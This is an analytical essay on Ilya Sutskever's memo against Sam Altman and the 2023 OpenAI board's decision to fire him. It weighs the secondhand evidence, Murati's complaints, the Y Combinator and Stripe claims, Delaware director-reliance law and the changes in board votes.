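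Part of the document is about how Altman handled his doubts about people. Murati asked him to bring concerns to her in person: "I don't want to find out from others". She wrote that he undermined the company's leadership when he went to others instead. She also complained that he would tell her an area was failing and say in the same conversation that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She proposed that he "get informed" by going to her first and asking for in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

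This may be the review that Sutskever copied into the memo, but no public source confirms it. If it is, the events Sutskever called retaliation probably began about a year before Altman's removal. Either way, the document is good evidence for the charge that Altman undermined his executives, because Murati wrote it more than a year before he was dismissed, when she had no board inquiry to influence, and sent it to Altman himself.

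On the retaliation, TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a short summary of Hagey's reporting, says that after Murati gave Altman her feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks. That person was almost certainly Yoon.

Sutskever understandably took this as a punishment. An executive may well feel that someone is building a case against her if an HR official sits in on a private meeting with the chief executive, and she is likely to be more careful about what she criticises next. Altman could do this without demoting her or saying anything hostile, which would explain the word "subtle".

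But companies also bring HR into meetings for ordinary reasons. Murati had just told Altman, in writing, that their working relationship was damaging the company. He might have wanted a mediator, or a witness in case they later disagreed about what was said. The public record doesn't show whether Murati agreed to Yoon's presence, what Yoon did in the meetings, or whether Murati lost any responsibilities, all of which would help show whether Altman meant to threaten Murati. Yoon could have answered most of these questions, but Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to her.

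Murati told the court that Altman had undermined her, and Field reports that she stood by her criticisms. Neither statement is testimony that he retaliated against her for making them, so the charge of retaliation rests on Sutskever's interpretation of events he knew about largely from her.

### Could ordinary mismanagement explain the episodes?

Altman attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust when Molo cross-examined him on 12 May 2026. Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman under oath of lying to, misleading or deceiving them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). KEYT, a Californian television station, quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

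Altman said little about particular events. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes Molo working through the accusations one by one while Altman asked him to cite specific testimony and said he was unaware of some of the allegations. Altman's denial is on the record, but none of these reports contains an answer from him on Kwon, on Pachocki or on the meetings with Yoon.

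In an interview with the New Yorker, Altman attributed the criticism of him to a tendency "to be too much of a conflict avoider". This explains a good deal. A chief executive who dislikes confrontation will put off answering Amodei's ultimatum and let Sutskever and Pachocki each leave his office feeling encouraged. He may prefer to have a third person in the room with an executive who has just criticised him. He can do all this without planning to set people against one another, though they may end up at odds anyway.

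Murati's testimony partly supports this reading. In the deposition that Peters covered, she said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and was asking him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. According to The Standard, she also wanted him to stay on as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. Sutskever drew on much the same material, most of it from her, but concluded that Altman had to be removed.

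Yet Murati also testified that Altman had told her something untrue about the safety board, and evidently saw no contradiction in calling that a management problem. Lying to a subordinate is both dishonest and bad management, so both explanations can be right.

Conflict avoidance explains the GPT-4 Turbo episode least well, because Altman made a specific claim to Murati about what the company's lawyers had decided, rather than smoothing over a quarrel between two colleagues. The lawyers' opinion mattered on this question, and Kwon did not recognise the claim. Altman and Kwon may have misunderstood each other. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director who is not the Diane Yoon of the memo, suggested another possible explanation. She told the New Yorker that Altman was no "Machiavellian villain" but was able to convince himself of the shifting claims in his own sales pitches. If she is right, he could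 have believed the false things he told Murati. He would then not have been lying in the strict sense, but Murati would still have been misinformed about what the lawyers thought.

Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Molo asked Altman at the trial whether he told people things because he believed they wanted to hear them, true or not. The New Yorker reports a very similar phrase in one of Sutskever's memos, about the danger of entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". This explanation would link the Pachocki episode to conflict avoidance, but it would not make it innocent, because a person can knowingly say something false to avoid an argument.

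Sutskever answered all such alternative explanations by pointing to the number of cases, and thezvi defends the same approach, arguing that none of Altman's lies is conclusive on its own but that taken together they show a clear pattern. This reasoning can be sound. If each of the five episodes had an even chance of an innocent explanation, and those chances were independent, the probability that all five were innocent would be one in 32, or about 3 per cent.

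The weak point is the assumption that the episodes are independent. If Altman avoided conflict by temperament, that one trait could explain several of them, and the odds would not multiply. The same is true if Murati, who supplied much of the material, tended to interpret his actions in the worst way. More episodes of the same kind from the same person make it more certain that something was wrong between Altman and his executives, but they help much less in determining whether the cause was dishonesty or an inability to say no.

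The board's public explanation for the removal concerned Altman's candour with the directors, but in the five episodes he was dealing mostly with executives. Sutskever was both a director and an executive, so what Altman told him about Pachocki could count as a communication with a board member, but the dispute was about Sutskever's job at the company. Farrow and Marantz report that the memos also accuse Altman of misrepresenting facts to board members. The passages lawyers read aloud at the deposition contain no clear example of this. The directors' best-documented complaint about such a misrepresentation, which concerned the GPT-4 features, came from Toner's own inquiries.

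## How much of the memo rested on secondhand evidence, and does that weaken it?

Sutskever had witnessed few of the events he described in the memo. Most of the public part is secondhand, usually from Murati. She had firsthand knowledge of some events. Altman spoke to her about GPT-4 Turbo, and Diane Yoon sat in on her meetings with him. But Murati had not worked at Y Combinator or Stripe, so she could only have been repeating others when she told Sutskever how Altman and Brockman had left those companies. Sutskever's failure to check the memo's claims weakens those two the most.

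### Altman's departure from Y Combinator

Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in and advises start-ups, before he became OpenAI's full-time chief executive in 2019. On the second page of the memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors". The behaviors he listed were creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and pitting people against each other, and he concluded that Altman had not managed Y Combinator well.

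The claim takes up only a few lines, but it could have been important. The five episodes described earlier all took place at OpenAI, and each involved Sutskever or Murati. If Altman's previous employer had got rid of him for the same conduct, the evidence would have come from people with no part in OpenAI's quarrels. It would also have been harder to blame the trouble at OpenAI on the strain of running such a fast-growing company.

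At the deposition, Eddy asked whether the claim was based on a conversation between Murati and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever said it was based on his own conversation with Murati, and agreed that she had been relating what Lightcap told her. Murati was his only source, and he had not tried to verify the story with Lightcap. The story had therefore passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before the directors read it. Lightcap may also have heard it from someone else; the released testimony doesn't cover how he knew.

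The wording of this story gives some reason to suspect that it changed over three retellings, because it closely resembles Murati's own complaints about OpenAI. In September 2022 she had objected in writing to "chaos and churn" at the company and to its habit of trying to do everything quickly. The memo's description of Altman at Y Combinator also mentions chaos and many new projects. Altman may have behaved the same way in both jobs. But Murati may also have retold Lightcap's story in the terms she already used for her own troubles with Altman, or remembered mainly the parts she recognised. Lightcap could have said which words in the memo's account were his.

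Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator with his wife, Jessica Livingston, and others, has repeatedly denied that Y Combinator fired Altman. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces his statements. In 2024 Graham wrote that Altman had run both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that if he was going to work at OpenAI full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it. Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham said, adding that they would also have been fine with Altman staying at Y Combinator and finding another chief executive for OpenAI.

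Graham returned to the subject in April 2026, after the New Yorker article came out. He denied that Y Combinator had "removed" Altman because its partners distrusted him, and said he kept insisting on this because it was annoying to read "false accounts of my own actions".

In the same exchange, though, Graham gave the memo some support. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a Y Combinator partner told him that some of the partners, himself included, had been unhappy with how Altman ran it. Graham replied that Altman had assured him and Livingston of the opposite, and so was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham then played this down, writing that every president of Y Combinator tends to say the partners are happy because nobody wants to admit to doing the job badly. Altman's successor, he wrote, had said the same and had also been mistaken.

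If Graham remembers the order of events correctly, he learned of the partners' unhappiness only after he asked Altman to choose, so it can't have been his reason for asking. But their unhappiness does fit Sutskever's statement that Altman was not managing Y Combinator well. In his statements, Graham does not mention chaos, too many new projects or Altman setting people against each other.

Livingston's request could also easily have become "pushed out" as people retold it. Altman had been doing two jobs, and she told him he could not keep doing both. A colleague who knew only that might honestly say that Y Combinator had pushed him out. The more serious error, if it is one, is about why he was asked to choose, since Livingston's request, as Graham describes it, would have been reasonable even if Altman had been an excellent manager.

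Graham knows his own reasons better than Lightcap, Murati or Sutskever could, so his account deserves more weight than a story that reached the directors through three people. It is not conclusive, because he is describing his own decision years later and others at Y Combinator may have seen it differently. Daring Fireball also points out that Graham insists nobody removed Altman but has conspicuously avoided saying that Altman is honest. Still, the memo's claim is disputed at best, and the directors should not have treated it as evidence that Altman had been dismissed before for the same conduct.

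Sutskever could not have read Graham's statements, which came after the removal. But he could have asked Lightcap, a colleague, how he knew. Murati had made this kind of check when Altman told her about the lawyers' view of GPT-4 Turbo. She asked Kwon, and his short reply on Slack became the best evidence in the memo.

### Brockman's departure from Stripe

At the bottom of the same page, Sutskever added that he understood Brockman had been "essentially fired from Stripe as well". Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company before he helped found OpenAI. When Eddy asked what the allegation was based on, Sutskever said, "Mira told me." He had not tried to verify it with Brockman.

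This claim has even less support than the one about Y Combinator, because nobody has said where Murati heard it. It is also hard to test, because the word "essentially" suggests that Stripe did not formally dismiss Brockman, so a record of his resignation would not disprove the claim. Someone would have to ask Brockman and Stripe's founders whether he left willingly, and they might give different answers.

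When Eddy asked Sutskever why he hadn't checked with Brockman, he said that it "didn't occur" to him, and when she pressed him, that it "just didn't". He didn't mention an obvious reason not to ask, which was that Brockman was close to Altman and would have wondered why a fellow director wanted to know.

The claim also has little to do with the case against Altman, because even if Stripe did force Brockman out, that wouldn't show whether Altman lied. At most, it would suggest that OpenAI's two most senior leaders had both been forced out of their previous companies. The words "as well" suggest this comparison, but it holds only if the Y Combinator story is true.

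### Who could have confirmed the claims

Eddy went through the memo and repeatedly asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to. The table lists Sutskever's answers, with "Not stated" where the released excerpts contain none.

| Claim or material | Sutskever's source | Who could have confirmed it | Did Sutskever ask them? | Did other directors ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Murati, repeating Lightcap | Lightcap, Graham, Livingston | Lightcap: no. He had the story only from Murati | Not stated |
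| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman, Stripe's founders | Brockman: no | Not stated |
| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon | No | Not stated |
| Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Daniela Amodei | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman took no position on Dario Amodei's demands | Partly his own involvement | Dario Amodei, Brockman | Not stated | Not stated |
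| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | His own dealings with Altman for one half; not stated for the other | Pachocki | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati, with a screenshot of her review | Diane Yoon | No | Not stated |
| Matters on which the memo names Peter Welinder as a witness | Not stated | Welinder | Not to his knowledge | Not to his knowledge |
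| Matters on which the memo suggests talking to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder | Not stated | McGrew, Ryder | Not stated | He did not know |

Sutskever confirmed that he had not asked Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon. All four worked at OpenAI in autumn 2023, so he could have reached any of them within a day. Welinder, a product executive, also worked there. When Eddy asked, Sutskever did not recall any discussion with the other directors about speaking to the people the memo named.

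The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Sutskever could testify only to what he knew, and D'Angelo, Toner or McCauley may have made enquiries without telling him. Eddy also had no reason to ask about checks that would have made the board look careful.

The Pachocki episode is the clearest example of Sutskever's firsthand knowledge, but that knowledge covered only what Altman had told Sutskever himself. The directors also needed Pachocki's account to establish that Altman had told Pachocki something different.

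Sutskever did not always have good knowledge of events he was involved in, either. Dario Amodei's demands concerned control of the research that Sutskever helped lead, yet Sutskever did not know exactly what they were. Murati knew much more about her dispute over GPT-4 Turbo than Sutskever knew about Amodei's demands, although Sutskever learned of her dispute secondhand. A report from someone who was there can be better evidence than the vague memory of someone who was only partly involved.

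### What Sutskever said about relying on Murati

Sutskever explained his lack of checking by saying, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." He said this when asked about Stripe and gave much the same answer about Kwon.

Sutskever's most quoted reflections came a few moments later, after he conceded that he had known only "through secondhand knowledge" whether Altman wanted GPT-4 Turbo to go to the DSB.

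Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. He said "No", but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When she asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he did not answer yes or no. He said such knowledge "can be very useful" but is "an invitation for further investigation".

In these answers, Sutskever admitted that he had been too sure of one fact, Altman's attitude to a particular safety review, and drew a general lesson about evidence. He did not retract the memo, and he did not say that Altman had been honest or that the board should have kept him.

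Sutskever's "No" does not show that he still stood by all 52 pages, either. Eddy had been asking about GPT-4 Turbo, so Sutskever may have meant only his view of that episode. He also had not spoken to Kwon, so it is unsurprising that he had come across no new facts about it that might have changed his mind.

Sutskever met his own standard in part by suggesting witnesses. But he was a director himself, and he did not make sure that anyone spoke to them.

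### How much the screenshots prove

People usually distrust secondhand evidence because someone repeating a story may misremember or embellish it. Screenshots largely avoid this problem for the words they show. Kwon's message to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo reads the same in Sutskever's memo as it would if Murati showed it to a judge. Nobody has publicly claimed that any of the screenshots is fake.

The screenshots are better evidence for some claims than for others. Kwon's message is excellent evidence of what Kwon thought, but weaker evidence of what Altman had said to Murati, because Kwon was reacting to her report of it. The screenshot of Murati's review of Altman proves that she criticised him, but not that her criticisms were fair.

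The text messages between Brockman and Altman, on the 43rd page, could be stronger evidence than either, because they contain Altman's own words. Sutskever did not remember at first how he got them, then said he thought they came from Murati. Eddy described them as texts between the two men, so it is unclear how Murati got them. Their content is not public.

Screenshots could do little to support the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe. A message in which Murati repeated what Lightcap had told her would accurately record her words, but it wouldn't help establish what happened at Y Combinator.

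### What the directors heard from Murati herself

Sutskever knew about Murati's disputes secondhand, but the other directors could ask her about them directly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati also expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to other directors. A director who asked her what Altman had said about GPT-4 Turbo would have heard a firsthand account. It is not known how many of the memo's episodes they discussed with her.

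She later repeated much of it under oath. She testified about the safety review and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, also told the court that Altman did not always tell the truth. By then she was running her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gave her a commercial interest in OpenAI's difficulties. She did not have that interest when she wrote down her complaints about Altman in September 2022.

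The directors also had some knowledge that did not come from Sutskever's conversations with Murati. They knew firsthand what Altman had told the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists two complaints of this kind besides the one about the GPT-4 features. Altman had not told them that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety committee. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Whether or not these complaints justified dismissing him, they concerned his candour with the board much more directly than anything about Stripe.

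Lawyers might call much of the memo hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that a party offers as proof of what they assert. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Boards don't have to follow that rule. Directors routinely rely on reports from employees, and they can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust him, without proving each incident in court.

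Some of Murati's evidence was not hearsay even by the courtroom definition. US federal rules let one party use the other's own statements against him, so Musk's lawyers could ask Murati what Altman had told her. The Y Combinator claim would have been much harder to admit as evidence, because Sutskever would have been repeating Murati, who was repeating Lightcap, and a judge would have wanted a separate justification for each step.

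The directors were free to ignore the hearsay rule, but they still had good reason to care about the problem behind it. Without questioning the person a story came from, they couldn't find out whether that person saw the event, guessed at it or heard about it from someone else.

### One main source and no reply from Altman

Sutskever's long memo and the similar complaints from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were only partly independent, though the board could easily have thought the two had reached the same conclusion separately. Each had dealt with Altman for years, but where Sutskever's knowledge came from Murati, his account added nothing to hers. If she had misunderstood Altman about the lawyers' opinion, Sutskever would have repeated the misunderstanding, and the directors would have heard it twice.

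Sutskever testified that the directors had asked him for "supporting screenshots", and he already believed that Altman should go, so he was not trying to collect a balanced sample. He picked the messages he used from those Murati had chosen to give him.

Two people who work closely together may exchange thousands of messages in a year. If Murati and Altman exchanged 5,000 and only one in a hundred showed him behaving badly, someone looking for bad examples could still find fifty, enough to fill a long memo. The directors would need to see some of the other 4,950 to judge whether those examples were typical. This matters most for a charge like "undermining his execs", which depends on how Altman usually behaved. It matters less for the GPT-4 Turbo episode, because if Altman knowingly lied about a safety review, his honest messages would not excuse it.

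Altman had no chance to supply the missing information. He could have told the directors what Kwon had said to him before he spoke to Murati, or why Yoon was in the meetings. He might have lied, but even a false answer would have given them something specific to check with Kwon and Yoon.

The best argument for leaving Altman out is that he would have made the discussions disappear, which is the reason Sutskever gave for not sending him the memo. Each conversation with an employee also carried some risk that Altman would hear of it. These concerns are serious when the subject of an inquiry is the chief executive, who can influence witnesses' careers and call on allies on the board.

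But secrecy does not explain all the missing checks. Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to McGrew and Ryder, so he evidently thought they could safely approach some employees. A director could also have asked Lightcap about Altman's departure from Y Combinator without mentioning a memo or a dismissal. And Sutskever told Eddy that speaking to the people named in the memo had not occurred to him. He never said he had weighed the risk of a leak against the value of checking.

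The directors rushed, which Sutskever later criticised, and so had less time to make up for the memo's reliance on secondhand evidence. They could easily have dropped the Stripe claim. For the retaliation charge, they needed at least to talk to Yoon, because it depended on what Altman had meant by bringing her into the room.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law protects directors who rely "in good faith" on the corporation's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors can also rely on an outside adviser if the corporation chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise.

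The Delaware Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had approved its sale after a meeting of about two hours. They relied mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and did not ask how he had arrived at the sale price, which he had suggested himself. The court found them grossly negligent. It held that directors are entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance" on a report, and that these directors should have made reasonable enquiries.

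OpenAI's independent directors had considerably more evidence. They had a long document from a company officer that included copies of messages, and they had talked to Sutskever and heard from Murati. Given this material, they do not seem to have relied blindly on the memo as a whole. The statute does not require directors to interview every possible witness or follow courtroom rules of evidence.

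The directors would find it harder to defend relying on the memo's weakest claims. The statute protects them from personal liability, but that protection doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. The memo also gave them some warning. Eddy noted that the passage on Y Combinator mentioned Murati's conversation with Lightcap, so any director who read the second page could see that Sutskever was repeating a secondhand account, and whom to ask about it.

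## How long had Sutskever considered removing Altman, and what was he waiting for?

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman long before any director asked him for screenshots. Near the end of her questioning, Eddy read him a sentence from Hagey's Wall Street Journal article that described him as waiting until "the board dynamics would allow for Altman to be replaced". She asked if that was correct, and he said yes.

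Sutskever corrected the next sentence she read from the article, about how he had expected employees to react, so he was not simply agreeing with everything. He also had little to gain from the admission, because it made the removal look premeditated.

When Eddy asked which dynamics he meant, Sutskever answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he attributed this to "a sequence of rapid departures", though he could not remember exactly who had left or why.

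Eddy then asked how long he had been planning to propose the removal. "For some time," he began, but objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman "didn't seem feasible". She asked instead how long he had been considering it, and he said, "At least a year."

The distinction is reasonable, since a person can want something for a year without acting on it. But Sutskever had also just agreed that he was waiting for an opportunity, which is more than occasional doubt. The released testimony doesn't show him doing anything towards removing Altman before autumn 2023, apart from talking with Murati.

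Sutskever recalled that he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", which means since November 2022 or earlier. If he remembered correctly, some of the best-known complaints about Altman came too late to have started him thinking about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Altman misinformed the directors about the GPT-4 approvals that December, and Pachocki's promotion came the following autumn. Murati's written criticisms of Altman, dated 30 September 2022, are early enough. But Sutskever gave this round figure from memory two years after the removal, so it can't establish the order of events that happened within a few weeks of each other.

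### Did he spend a year gathering evidence?

The claim that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence comes from the opening sentence of Reuters' report on the trial. But later in the report, he confirms that he had been thinking for at least a year about taking action to remove Altman. The report does not state how long he worked on the document or quote him saying that he collected evidence for a year.

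Most of the other courtroom coverage fits the deposition. 94.1 The Duke's *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the same wire story, says he had been "thinking about taking action" for at least a year. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) also says he was thinking about his concerns, and Bloomberg Government puts that period at about a year. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) reports that he prepared his document at other directors' request. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* comes closest to Reuters' opening, but it says he spent "months" gathering evidence rather than a year.

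Reuters most likely combined two separate answers in its opening sentence. Sutskever considered the removal for a year or more but gathered the evidence much later. When he sent the memo, he had reportedly been talking for weeks to the directors who received it, so even "months" may overstate how long he spent gathering evidence. The memo covers events going back to 2020 or earlier, but that doesn't mean he collected evidence for years, because Murati could take a screenshot of an old message at any time.

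The memo would look different if Sutskever had spent a year collecting evidence against Altman without the directors' knowledge. The better-supported account is that he told them his opinion first and looked for evidence when they asked.

### Three directors leave

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left by November, leaving six.

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, announced in early March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. He also sat on Microsoft's board.

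Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, resigned the same month. She had twins with Musk, who was starting a competing AI company. On 25 February she texted a friend that she had to leave the board because "E's effort has become well known". According to the published notes on the text, which became a trial exhibit, Altman had called her that day to tell her she had to go, so he helped bring about the smaller board that later dismissed him.

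Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left in the summer of 2023 to run for president.

The table assumes that removing Altman took a majority of all the directors in office.

| Period in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Sutskever and the three independent directors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until March | 9 | 5 | 4, one too few | Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd |
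| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 4, just enough | Altman, Brockman, Hurd |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | 4, just enough | Altman, Brockman |

Hoffman's and Zilis's departures together lowered the majority needed to remove Altman from five votes to four. If only one of them had left, the board would have had eight members and a majority would still have been five. Hurd's departure did not change the number of votes needed, but it left one fewer director who might have defended Altman or warned him. In November the directors voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra, so Sutskever's side had exactly the four votes it needed.

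Before March, Sutskever would have needed support from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. He evidently thought none of them would give it, but the evidence on Zilis is mixed. She testified that she had major concerns about ChatGPT's release because nobody had notified the board in advance. Field (2026), in The Verge's live blog of the trial, reported her saying that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. She can't have meant the entire board literally, since Altman was on it, but she may have been more open to criticism of him than Sutskever supposed.

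But Zilis and Altman were on good terms. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Altman testified that he thought highly of her and valued her advice. He also said he had kept her on the board partly to stay friendly with Musk. On the day of the removal, when she was no longer a director, she texted Altman that she hoped he was all right. Sutskever would have taken a serious risk by confiding in her in early 2023, even if she might eventually have voted with him.

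### Why he wanted Altman gone

Sutskever had doubted Altman's motives since at least September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI. He and Brockman sent Altman and Musk a joint email, later Exhibit 158 at the trial, in which they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations "because we don't understand your cost function". A cost function is the quantity a machine learning system is trained to minimize, so they meant that they could not tell what he really wanted.

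They gave a specific reason, telling Altman that his "stated reasons" for wanting the title of chief executive had changed. They also asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. According to The Verge, which published the wording, Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

In the 2017 email, six years before the removal, Sutskever complained that Altman's explanations kept changing, which resembles the memo's charge that Altman told people conflicting things. But the email doesn't show that Sutskever wanted him out, and Sutskever then worked under Altman for years. Brockman, who later sided with Altman, signed the email too. The two men were at least as hard on Musk, warning that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Zilis told Musk that Altman, too, had lost a lot of trust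 in Brockman and Sutskever and found their messages inconsistent and at times childish.

The question of who would control AGI came up again in 2023. Sutskever reportedly told another director that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". His doubts are said to have grown as he became convinced that AGI was close. If he thought the consequences of having the wrong person in charge had become much worse, that would explain why he tolerated Altman's behaviour in 2019 but objected to it in 2023, even if Altman had not changed.

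At the trial, Sutskever gave a more practical reason for supporting the firing. He said an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone reach a grand goal, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This fits his belief that such a company could not build AGI safely.

By the time of his deposition, Sutskever was less hopeful that any company would find a better person. He told Eddy that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would, with very few exceptions, most likely be very good at power, and that choosing that person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would call a saint to get the job. He said this was his view "right now", so it doesn't show what he believed in 2023. But if he was right, replacing Altman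 might only have given the job to someone else who was very good at power.

Sutskever told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. It is unclear when those talks began or how far Murati agreed with him, since she wanted Altman to stay. They may have discussed the same problem for months while wanting different solutions.

### Toner's article

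Sutskever nearly helped Altman remove Toner from the board, though she was one of the directors whose votes he needed to remove Altman. In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published an article that criticised OpenAI and compared it unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever told Eddy that he did not recall the criticism, only that the article praised Anthropic. He had found it "a strange thing for her to do", and when Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for a director, he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate".

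Sutskever had discussed with Altman, and possibly with others, whether Toner should be asked to leave the board. When Eddy asked if he had supported that, he said, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

This is awkward for Sutskever because Toner was one of the three directors who received the memo that autumn. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, in video testimony, she described his approach to her as a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. He had not been close to her before that and said they had interacted "not too frequently" in 2023. The released excerpts do not show whether he backed her departure before or after first confiding in her.

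If Sutskever agreed with Altman before talking with Toner, he may have changed his mind about her once they talked. If he agreed afterward, he may have done so to avoid making Altman suspicious, in which case he was misleading Altman while accusing him of misleading others. He may also have thought both that Toner had behaved badly and that Altman should go. Sutskever did not explain, and Eddy moved on to another subject.

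Without Toner, the board could still have removed Altman. Three of the five remaining members would have had to vote for it, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could have done so. But if the board had then filled her seat with someone friendly to Altman, removing him would have taken four votes out of six, and the three of them would have been one short.

### A settled judgement or an opportunity?

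Sutskever may have concluded by late 2022 that Altman should not run OpenAI, then acted when the board was able to remove him. His testimony and his talks with Murati support this interpretation. He may instead have taken advantage of a board that had lost a third of its members and not yet replaced them.

The dates don't fit the first reading perfectly. Sutskever and the three independent directors had enough votes from March 2023, but he did not send the memo until autumn. If he was waiting only for votes, he waited about half a year longer than necessary. Part of the delay makes sense, because a director who is "not obviously friendly" with Altman is not necessarily willing to fire him, and Sutskever barely knew what Toner and McCauley thought. But Pachocki's promotion, which reportedly upset Sutskever, came shortly before he acted. It can't have started doubts he had already held for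 a year, but it may well have prompted him to act on them.

Sutskever also does not seem to have spent a year counting votes, since he would then hardly have supported removing Toner. Earlier, according to Brockman's testimony as reported by Lopatto (2026), Zilis had stayed on the board because Sutskever, Altman and Brockman trusted her, while other directors wanted her gone. Sutskever was still siding with Altman on who should be a director when he began to think about removing him, or not long before.

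There is also no sign that Sutskever caused the three departures. They had ordinary causes, and the six remaining directors had the same authority over the chief executive as the original nine. Waiting for a board that might listen was not improper in itself, particularly since Sutskever believed Altman would otherwise shut the discussion down.

The better criticism is that waiting let Sutskever avoid persuading anyone inclined to defend Altman. Hoffman, for instance, might have asked in 2023 who had told Sutskever this and whether he had checked it, as Eddy asked two years later. On the smaller board, only Altman and Brockman were likely to ask those questions in Altman's defense, and Sutskever kept the memo from both.

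## Why did Sutskever call the process rushed, and why did he then support Altman's return?

Sutskever helped remove Altman on a Friday and had publicly said he regretted it by the following Monday morning. At his deposition two years later, Eddy asked him whether the process leading up to the removal had been correct. He avoided a yes or no, saying, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed." He attributed this to the board's inexperience, and when she asked what the board was inexperienced in, he said, "In board matters." At the trial in May 2026, he added that the board had taken poor legal advice.

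The answer suited Eddy, whose next questions were about how rarely Sutskever had dealt with Toner and McCauley in 2023 and whether he saw them as experts in AI safety. These questions made the rush look like the work of two outsiders who knew little about the company. But Sutskever had been talking about the whole board, which included him. The removal needed four votes and only four directors were willing to vote for it, so any of them could have delayed it by asking for another week. Nothing in the released testimony suggests that Sutskever asked for more time.

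The directors said in their announcement that the removal followed "a deliberative review process". Sutskever was one of the four directors behind that statement, and he came close to retracting it when he called the process rushed.

### From the memo to the announcement

The memo's exact date is not public, so outsiders can't tell how many days the directors had it before they acted. In a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner said the directors were already talking quite seriously about firing Altman by late October 2023 (reported for Fortune in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

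The last two days are much clearer. The Verge Today (2026) dates the decision to Thursday 16 November, when the four directors signed it. Hagey's Wall Street Journal article describes a video call that afternoon and another to Murati that night. On Friday evening, Brockman posted his own timeline of that day on X.

| When (2023, Pacific time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn | Sutskever tells the independent directors what he thinks of Altman, and they ask him for screenshots |
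| Autumn, exact date unknown | He sends them the memo |
| Late October | The directors are seriously discussing whether to fire Altman |
| Thursday 16 November | Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo sign the removal |
| Thursday evening | They tell Murati and ask her to become interim chief executive; Sutskever texts Altman to arrange a call |
| Friday 17 November, noon | Sutskever tells Altman on a video call that he is fired |
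| Friday, 12:23 p.m. | Sutskever sends Brockman a link to a call and tells him he is off the board |
| About the same time | OpenAI publishes the announcement |

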